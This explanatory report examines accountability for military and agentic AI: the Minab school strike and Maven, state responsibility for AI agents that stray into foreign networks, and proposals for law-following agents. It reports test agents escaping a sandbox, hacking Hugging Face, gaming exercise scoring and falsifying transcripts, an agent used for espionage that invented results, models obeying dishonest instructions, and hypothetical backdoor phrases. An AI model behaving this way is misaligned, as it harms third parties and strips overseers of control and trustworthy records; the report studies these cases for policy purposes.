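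In Bloomberg's September investigation, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Maven had cut some work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI overstates this evidence, because overreliance is a fault in how people used the system.

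Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying "intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for errors that people missed. The addition suggests that the check some staff were relying on did not exist in February. It is not an admission of fault, because companies often improve products after accidents they did not cause.

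Military leaders have stressed that a person made the final decision. Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nothing published about Minab contradicts this description of the approval procedure. But even an approver with full authority to refuse a strike has no good reason to do so if they see only an old label and a set of coordinates.

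These accounts are mostly compatible. People mislabelled the building long before the military used Maven. Maven then helped the military assemble targets faster than staff could recheck them, and an officer approved the result. The accounts conflict mainly over the warnings, which CNN's sources say commanders bypassed and Bloomberg's sources say Maven failed to give. The two reports may describe different software, in which case a warning in the target-development platform might never have appeared in Maven.

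The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that platforms like Maven can show how recent their data is and prompt users to verify it. If so, whoever configured Maven without those prompts should have to explain why, but published accounts do not identify that person. The inquiry could settle this by comparing what each system displayed with what the approving officer saw.

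### Could it have happened without AI?

The US military made a similar mistake in 1999, when its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was "spread thin".

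No system like Maven was involved in the 2015 Kunduz hospital strike either. Médecins Sans Frontières had given the US military the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on a list of protected sites, but the gunship's crew took off in a hurry without that list. As at Minab, one part of the military had information that could have saved the victims, but it did not reach the people who needed it.

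Maven's most likely contribution was to increase the number of targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days. Airwars found that the opening days of the war involved more sites than the start of other recent US or Israeli campaigns.

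When checking time is fixed, mistaken strikes can increase faster than the number of targets. To use invented figures, suppose 1% of a military's target entries are wrong and its analysts have 100 hours for a final check. With 100 targets, they can spend an hour on each. If they catch 90% of errors at that pace, the campaign will include an average of 0.1 mistaken strikes. With 1,000 targets, they have six minutes for each. If they then catch half the errors, five of the ten wrong entries will get through. Ten times as many targets lead to 50 times as many mistaken strikes, even though the share of wrong entries is the same.

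Hiring more analysts would help, and so would hitting fewer targets on the first day. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Senior commanders and civilian leaders chose the pace, and they could have waited for checks on targets that were not going to move. The school had been visibly separate from the base for about a decade. The pace of the strikes can explain why a final check failed, but not why nobody corrected the entry in the years after 2019.

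More AI might have prevented the strike. Albergotti says an internet search, or software that compares old and new satellite images, could have revealed the school, which also appeared in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to check the target database against public services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any discrepancy. An AI agent could check thousands of entries this way long before a war. But someone would have to assign it the job, and the analyst's note from 2019 shows that an error can stay in the database after someone finds it.

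### Who has seen the inquiry?

Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. A week after the strike, President Trump told reporters that Iran had done it. According to Cohen, the military had by then finished the first two stages of its standard battle damage assessment, which indicated that American forces had hit the school.

The Pentagon assigned its formal investigation to an unnamed general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the report in April. That version went to Central Command, which had commissioned the report and had also set the coordinates for the strike. Even if the investigator was independent, the command under investigation could control what happened to the findings.

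By early July, the military had also not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts usually examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources said that omitting it after such a notable strike was unprecedented. A US official replied that the general's investigation was meant to replace it, and that a body unconnected with the agencies involved needed to investigate the strike. The reply has some merit, because the DIA had supplied the wrong label and would have been reviewing its own mistake. But a source said the two reviews could have run at the same time.

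The missing review also matters for the rest of the war. Central Command restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders still launching strikes could not learn from them. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides.

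Cohen's sources also suggested a political motive, saying that senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025. That year a third-stage review contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the administration later dismissed the DIA's director. If the sources are right, the only publicly known dismissal in this chain of events came before the school strike and followed an unwelcome assessment.

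Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for an explanation. More than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March about Minab and the use of AI to select targets. In July, about two dozen Democratic senators wrote that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, also said Congress had not received enough information. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval might not be enough to control decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

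In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would stay secret until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg for this, adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released it. The elections went badly for Republicans, and Democrats will be able to subpoena the report when they take over the committees in January.

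The United Nations has said the strike probably meets the legal definition of a war crime, according to Erfan. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. But neither organisation can punish anyone or make the Pentagon hand over its evidence.

The Pentagon has been quicker to explain other strikes. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. After the Kunduz hospital strike, President Obama apologised within days, and the military published a redacted report in just under seven months. Médecins Sans Frontières never got the independent inquiry it wanted, but the public learned what had gone wrong, and the military disciplined some of those responsible.

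Investigators of the Minab strike seem to have had plenty of evidence, including database entries, the analyst's note and interviews with the people involved, and they had a standard to apply. But Congress and the victims' families do not have access to the findings, and no known consequence has followed. Better logs from Maven might clarify who saw which warning, but they would not help Congress or any other outside body while the Pentagon can keep them secret.

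### Fewer people, more software

Before the war, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources. The cuts also stopped the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had created at Congress's direction, from updating no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places.

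Calling the bombing a natural result of these cuts, as one former Pentagon official did, is probably too strong. Wes Bryant, who joined the centre in 2024, told the Associated Press that staff there already knew the no-strike list was out of date. The analyst's note had also gone unused for several years before the cuts. A full team might have missed the school too, but it would have included people whose job was to look for such mistakes.

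Central Command has since turned to AI for some of this work, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Software could check far more sites than ten people can. It would be most useful if it drew on maps and images from outside the target database, since checking a wrong entry against the same database would not reveal the error. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

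If commanders bypassed warnings before Minab, more warnings may not help. The Pentagon could block strikes based on old intelligence until a named officer either verified the intelligence or recorded a reason for going ahead. This would make warnings harder to ignore, much as paperwork in Allegheny County made it harder for staff to reject an algorithm's advice, and investigators would know whom to question. The Pentagon has no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). In March, weeks after the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives the system long-term status.

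The evidence that Maven makes strikes safer is weak. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, examines Somalia, where US forces began using the program's early image-recognition software in December 2017. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after the software was introduced and finds no evidence that it reduced harm. The military keeps secret which strikes the software assisted, so the analysis compares the periods before and after its introduction rather than strikes with and without it.

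That makes it hard to say what caused the increase. In March 2017 the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and more strikes could kill more civilians whatever software the military used. The early software only detected objects in images and video, whereas the system used in Iran could suggest and rank targets. The Somali evidence counts against confident claims that Maven protects civilians, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the additional deaths.

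Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria in which Maven's role is better known. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said the three were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim that they were civilians. It opened a second review after journalists investigated, but never released the results.

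## Is a state answerable for what its AI agents do on other people's networks?

A country that sends an AI agent into a foreign network is usually legally answerable for what the agent does there, even if no official intended any damage. Lawyers call this state responsibility, a state's duty under international law to answer for and repair its own wrongful acts. This duty does not depend on finding a guilty officer, so Iran could demand reparation for the Minab strike without knowing who approved it. But American missiles leave recognisable debris, while an agent found on a hospital's servers may leave no sign of which country sent it, or whether any country did.

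### When is an act the state's own?

The main rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Four articles on attribution matter most for AI agents:

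- **State organs (Article 4).** A state answers for its ministries, armed forces and officials, whatever their rank.
- **Bodies exercising public authority (Article 5).** It also answers for a body that its law empowers to do government work, such as a private firm that guards prisoners.
- **Acts beyond instructions (Article 7).** It remains answerable when such an organ or body exceeds its authority or disobeys orders, provided it was acting in its official capacity.
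- **Private actors under direction or control (Article 8).** It answers for private people who act on its instructions, or under its direction or control.

A claims commission applied the idea behind Article 7 in 1929, in the case of Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman living in Mexico. Two Mexican officers demanded money from him, took him to a barracks and shot him. Nobody had ordered them to, but the commission held Mexico responsible because the men had used their position as officers to do it.

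Article 8 is harder for a victim to use. In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for all the abuses of the Nicaraguan rebels it had armed and trained. To be responsible, it would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test for organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice kept its own test in 2007. A government that only pays a hacking group may therefore not be responsible for each of the group's break-ins.

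### An agent reaches a hospital

Suppose a military agency tells an agent to list the machines and connections on a hostile government's network without changing anything. A company that maintains the network also maintains the servers of a hospital in a neutral country. The agent spreads through the company's connection to the hospital, where its activity overloads the patient-records system for two days and surgeons have to postpone operations. Nobody at the agency chose the hospital or knew that the agent could reach it.

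A court could treat the agent as an instrument, like a missile that strays off course. The officers' decision to launch the agent would then be the state's conduct under Article 4, and the outage would be a result of that conduct. The court could also treat the agent as something like an official, in which case spreading to the hospital would be the agent's own act. Article 7 would still make the state answerable, even though the act went beyond the agent's instructions.

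The comparison with an instrument fits existing law better. Under Article 4, a state's organs include any person or entity with that status in the state's own law, which a military agency's software does not normally have. But the choice of comparison affects the result in some cases. The table shows whether the agent's spread to the hospital would probably count as the state's conduct.

| Who runs the agent | Agent as instrument | Agent as something like an official |
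|---|---|---|
| Military officers | Yes, because they launched it | Yes, although it went beyond its instructions |
| A company with public powers granted by law | Yes, because the company launched it | Yes, although it went beyond its instructions |
| A company acting on the agency's instructions | Probably, because the agency asked for the launch | Doubtful, because Article 7 does not cover private actors |
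| Military officers, but the agent entered the hospital for a purpose unrelated to its task | Yes, because they launched it | Doubtful, because the agent may not have been acting in an official capacity |

The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that a state which gives private people lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. If the state controls a specific operation, it is answerable for conduct integral to that operation, but not for incidental conduct that escapes its control. A government could argue that the visit to the hospital was incidental. This argument may become more common if governments run cyber operations jointly with AI companies. In *AI-Cyber Operations*, Bearman (2026) urges both sides to create safeguards for such partnerships.

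The two approaches also differ when a rule forbids only deliberate harm. The law of state responsibility does not generally require intent, but a particular obligation may. Suppose the agent's log shows that it recognised the servers as a hospital's and continued anyway, while the officers responsible for it did not know. The hospital's government could argue that the state using the agent knew what it was doing if the agent is treated like an official, but not if it is treated as an instrument, because then only the officers' knowledge counts.

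Treating the agent as an instrument is still the safer rule, because otherwise a government could reduce its responsibility by giving its agents more freedom. The main objection is that an agent can act so unexpectedly that launching it no longer seems to have caused the damage. A state does not have to make reparation for injury that is too remote from its wrongful act. But AI agents have already broken into systems far outside their tasks, so a military agency would struggle to argue that this agent's departure from its task was unforeseeable.

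In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine, which spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in Pennsylvania. Unlike ordinary software such as NotPetya, an AI agent can choose a new route during an operation, so its operators are less able to predict where it will go by studying its code in advance.

### What could the hospital's government claim?

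The hospital's government must also show that the state breached an obligation. In wartime, hospitals have special protection. In peacetime, international law does not generally forbid spying, and governments disagree about when an intrusion violates another state's sovereignty. Britain says no separate rule of sovereignty applies to cyber operations that fall short of prohibited intervention, which involves coercion. France says an intrusion into French systems can itself be a violation. The hospital's government has a fairly strong claim because the records system stopped working. Its claim would be weaker if the agent had only read the files.

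If the claim succeeds, the responsible state must end the intrusion and repair the harm, for instance by paying for the lost operations. But the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, and fewer than half of UN members have given general consent in advance.

The hospital could sue in a national court, but it would face state immunity, the rule that generally protects one country from the courts of another. In 2017, a US appeals court dismissed an American's lawsuit accusing Ethiopia of infecting his computer in Maryland with spyware. The relevant exception to immunity required the whole wrong to occur in the United States, and Ethiopia had allegedly acted from abroad. In 2022, a British court let a Saudi dissident sue Saudi Arabia over alleged spyware, because British law has an exception for personal injury caused in Britain.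 Under such an exception, a patient whose condition worsened during the outage might be able to sue even if the hospital could not.

### Who sent the agent?

All of this assumes that the hospital's government knows who sent the agent. In law, attribution means deciding whether known conduct counts as a state's. Security researchers also use the word for finding out who acted, which is a question of fact. Investigators might trace an agent to a company's account without learning whether a government instructed the company. They might also identify everyone involved and still disagree about whether the government had effective control.

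A commercial AI agent can make the factual question easier, because the company that runs the model may have a record of what its users asked for. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating it, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

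Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak of several operations per second. People still chose the targets, approved each move from scouting to breaking in, and decided what data to take. In one illustration, the agent works for one to four hours while the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. If those operators worked for a state, the state could hardly argue that the agent had acted on its own.

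Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not set out its evidence for China's involvement. It describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and reports signs that the group passed its access to other teams. These features suggest an intelligence operation, but they do not identify a government, and a large criminal group could share some of them. Anthropic may have withheld better evidence to avoid helping hackers evade detection.

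The term "state-sponsored" also leaves the legal question open. If the operators were intelligence officers, Article 4 would attribute their conduct to China. If they were contractors, a victim would probably have to prove under Article 8 that China instructed or controlled them.

Investigators would have had to check even a complete record of the agent's work. The operators lied to Claude about who they were, so their messages were poor evidence of their identity. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so its account of a break-in did not prove that one had occurred. If a government runs an AI model on its own computers, no outside company has a record of what the agent did.

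### What could investigators learn about the Hugging Face break-in?

The best-documented case of many AI agents acting together online was a company's test. In July 2026, OpenAI gave agents a set of hacking exercises in an environment it intended to be isolated. Some of the exercises were impossible. Agents got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a military agency had run the same test, Article 7 would probably have made the state answerable, although the government might have argued that the agents were trying to pass their exercises, not doing official work.

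OpenAI let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

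The investigators could reconstruct motives from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The agents wanted to find out how OpenAI would score the exercises so that they could cheat. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but many wanted to help the other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Investigators of a human conspiracy rarely have such a record of the participants' thoughts, though an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

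The records were unusually full but not complete. METR picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. Some transcripts were cut short, and a small share of the agents' communication took place elsewhere.

Agents had also tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified actions. The investigators found small, obvious tests but could not rule out better-hidden falsifications. They found no sign that an agent had successfully deleted past records, but agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July.

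The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Its analysis contained errors, some of which they did not notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

The inquiry left out most questions about people's conduct. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents had done and why. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage to security, how training had produced the behaviour, and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The inquiry therefore could not determine whether anyone at OpenAI had been negligent. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry that also covered the causes in training could take weeks or months.

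OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR said that the redactions, apart from those it marked, left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some editing and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings.

### Can a court get the rest?

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. On this account, the agents were instruments and OpenAI was at fault for choosing to run them without enough supervision.

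California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from those practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

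California relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on hacking law. That may help, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj explains in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026). Rossini also sees gaps in the law on liability for agents in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026), especially the liability of the companies that develop the models. Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, said in July that the company would not sue for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026), so without public authorities the break-in might never have reached a court.

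Those authorities have also had trouble getting records. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. The company allegedly answered subpoenas with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) has also issued a subpoena. If California's case continues, a judge could order OpenAI to hand over internal documents that METR's inquiry did not cover.

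OpenAI's agents also crossed a border in June, when they broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance system. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records, and that Australia's government heard about the intrusion almost three months later. The United States is not responsible merely because OpenAI is an American company. Australia would have to show that OpenAI acted with public authority or under government direction, or that the United States breached a duty of its own, for example by knowingly letting the attack continue.

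### Would a secret state operation get an inquiry?

A secret operation would probably not get an inquiry as open as METR's. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and could contact OpenAI, which then had customers, investors and regulators to reassure. In a secret operation, the hospital might see only a server fault. If its government suspected a foreign agency, the agency could deny everything, and no foreign court could realistically make it hand over the agent's log. That log might be the only full record, because an agent built for spying might also remove its traces from the hospital's servers.

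The victim's side can still investigate what it controls. After the WannaCry attack disrupted English hospitals in 2017, Britain's National Audit Office investigated how badly prepared the health service had been, but it could not question the attackers, whom Britain and the United States later identified as North Korean. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the NotPetya attack, but Russia has not handed them over. Small countries rarely have the intelligence services to identify attackers alone. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) calls for a European Union strategy for monitoring autonomous agents in real time, which could preserve evidence before an agent or its operators remove it.

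The state that sent the agent could hold an inquiry, but it would probably stay secret. The Pentagon has yet to publish its inquiry even into the Minab strike, which was widely known. American law requires the defense secretary to notify congressional committees of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. An operation meant only to map a network may not meet the legal definition of such an operation, and the committees would depend on the Pentagon to recognise what had happened at the hospital. Members who learned the details could question officials and cut funding, but they could not normally tell the hospital.

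In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) calls for the government to examine the systemic failures behind such incidents. For secret operations, Congress could require agencies to send sealed agent logs to an inspector general with the necessary clearance, and to report any agent that spreads beyond the approved target. It could also require the government to warn a foreign hospital through an intermediary that an intruder is on its servers, without naming the sender. The hospital could then restore its systems sooner, but it still wouldn't know whom to ask for compensation.

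## Should an AI agent refuse an unlawful order, and who decides its limits?

Secret operations often become public because a participant objects. An unlawful policy usually needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse, resign, tell a journalist or testify. If AI agents replace most of these people, a leader may need only a few loyal staff. Some legal scholars therefore want agents that refuse to break the law, but somebody has to decide what those agents will treat as unlawful.

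### How refusal limits power

In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon soon had to accept a new special prosecutor.

American soldiers have a duty to obey only lawful orders. A soldier who commits a crime under orders has no defence if he knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. Federal law also protects civilian employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law. Refusing is still risky for a soldier, because courts-martial presume that orders are lawful and can imprison him if the order turns out to be lawful.

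People often obey unlawful orders. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians, and the public did not learn of the massacre for more than a year. The army opened a full investigation after Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier, wrote to members of Congress about what men who were there had told him. A court-martial later convicted Lieutenant William Calley, who had argued that he was following orders.

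Even rare objections matter when a policy needs many people. Suppose an unlawful order requires 50 officials, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing it or exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

or about 92%. If 50 copies of one AI model do the same work and all respond alike, the chance is only 5%. The contrast is smaller in practice, because leaders can choose compliant officials and copies of a model don't always respond identically. But the calculation also shows why the model's training matters so much. If the model reliably refused such orders, all 50 copies would refuse.

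### Law-following agents and "AI henchmen"

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of loyal agent. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that benefits the person it works for. It may still obey many laws out of caution, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. A law-following agent also serves its user, but refuses to act illegally even when nobody would find out. It must also refuse to use illegal means to a lawful end. For example, if a benefits agency told it to reduce fraud, it would not break into claimants' email accounts to look for evidence.

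The argument is strongest for government, where the threat of punishment restrains human officials but not software. In one of the article's examples, a prisoner needs daily medicine for a month to save his eyesight. The warden wants to make an example of him for a disrespectful remark, so he forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same, he cannot sue the agent, because it is not a legal person. The state is immune, and the medical staff are not liable because the agent deceived them.

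The prisoner might try to sue whoever put the agent in charge, but the litigation over Michigan's MiDAS system showed how hard it is to hold supervisors liable for what a system did. An agent that refused to forge the note would protect the prisoner's sight, which a lawsuit could not restore.

Refusing to break the law is different from enforcing it on other people. O'Keefe and colleagues want to control the agent's own conduct, and their definition doesn't require an agent to report its manager, lock the manager out of a computer or stop someone else's crime. An agent that did these things would be exercising police powers that no legislature had given it, and it might be acting on a misunderstanding.

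An AI agent that can only refuse an unlawful order is a weaker check than an official who can also leak or testify. A manager could reword the order until the agent complied, or give it to a different model, without anyone outside the office finding out. An agency could reduce this risk by automatically sending a record of each refusal to its inspector general, who would decide whether to investigate.

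Agents would not have to obey every law. O'Keefe and colleagues care much more about murder and constitutional violations than about jaywalking. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that Congress attach conditions to the money agencies spend on agents. Before using agents for work such as surveillance, prosecution or running prisons, an agency would have to show in a specified test that the agents follow the law. An agent that writes leaflets for national parks might be exempt.

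Lack of legal knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle for AI agents. The 2025 article cites a benchmark on which GPT-4, then two years old, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that o3, a later OpenAI model, earned several A+ grades on law school exams. But an agent can recognise that an order is illegal and still carry it out.

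### Do models refuse?

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people ask machines to cheat and whether the machines comply. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to delegate the reporting to a machine by giving it explicit rules, about 75% were honest. When they instead set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were honest.

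People could profit from lying by setting the machine a goal, without telling it to lie. A minister could do something similar by ordering an agent to cut benefit spending by a tenth and never asking how. An agent that refused only explicit requests to break the law would offer little protection against such an order.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* also describes experiments in which people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a large language model. Given fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human agents 42%. In a second task, reporting income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating made models comply less, but usually did not stop them entirely. A leader who wanted an unlawful order carried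 out would also have a reason to remove any such prohibition.

These experiments are only a loose guide to public service. The human agents had no careers to lose by refusing, so officials might comply more often than they did. But lying about a die roll is not a crime, and officials might refuse more often if an order would seriously hurt someone. The models are also old, and newer ones may refuse more. Still, the study shows that a model can be much more obedient than the person it replaces, so an agency should test for this before replacing people with a model.

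In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested whether models choose unlawful means in a simulated war. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 made decisions for countries in 90 simulated crises, each lasting several turns. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The average score for simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

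Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. But the study used ordinary commercial models, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The study also compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether human officers would have attacked fewer civilian targets in the same scenarios.

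In a more recent case involving real computers, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face without orders to do so. Most of the agents ran on a research model, and released models may behave better, but the incident is a reason not to assume that an agent with a lawful task will use only lawful means.

None of this evidence directly measures how agents respond to unlawful government orders. A better test would give an agent the tools and files of a real office and a mixture of lawful, unlawful and doubtful orders, some with a government lawyer's approval attached. It would count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful obedience, and give the same orders to experienced officials for comparison. But O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that an agent might follow the law more carefully when it is being watched.

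### When the law is unclear

In August 2002, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, advised that waterboarding would not violate the federal law against torture. In 2004, the office withdrew the memo containing its main reasoning. An AI agent built to accept the executive's official interpretation would have followed the original advice. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might have refused, but it might also refuse lawful policies because its reading was eccentric.

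O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict how a court would rule. This would give the agents a standard from outside the executive branch, but some questions about the laws that bind the executive almost never reach a court. It is also unsettled whether Congress could require the president's agents to reject the president's interpretation of the law. And if every agent in government followed the courts, one judge's mistake could change how they all behave at once. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

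The article also cites a proposal that military AI could stay out of ambiguous constitutional crises and leave them to human soldiers. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders would then remain a check on power only if the armed forces still had enough human soldiers for their refusal to matter.

A mistaken refusal can also lead to deaths. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report a concern that an autonomous weapon might wrongly refuse to attack a lawful target and endanger the troops relying on it. The risk is greatest where the law requires a difficult judgment, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. An agent could refuse only clearly illegal orders and pass doubtful ones to a person, but in combat there may be no time to consult one.

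Commanders would probably want a way to override a refusal. If one commander could override every refusal alone, the agent would again carry out any order that commander gave. Requiring a military lawyer or a second officer to agree would be slower, but two people would have to explain the decision. In an emergency, the second person could review the override immediately afterwards, which would make an unlawful strike harder to hide but would not prevent it.

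Developers may also be unable to make an agent's obedience to the law last. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, undermines the assumption that they can. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods often fail. A model might also contain a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off its legal limits, and whoever knew the phrase would control agents that had passed the official test.

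### Who chooses the limits?

AI companies train most of the models that governments use, so the companies' employees influence what those models refuse. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, after Google tried to make its images more varied. Many critics concluded that AI companies were building their own politics into their products. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law is a more legitimate source of limits than a company's values, because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

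A company that trained its model to obey the law would still have considerable power, because it would decide how literally the model reads statutes and how certain the model must be before refusing. In a case like the waterboarding memo, those choices could determine whether the agent took part, although no voter had approved them. Participants at the 2025 workshop also worried that giving agents legal duties would distract from the developers. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring companies to publish their choices and having an independent body run the tests.

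Obeying the law may also not be enough. As *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out, some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. For example, an official might lawfully read one person's public posts and buy commercial records of where that person's phone has been. AI agents could do this for millions of people, under laws that legislators wrote when nobody had enough staff to do it on that scale.

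### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

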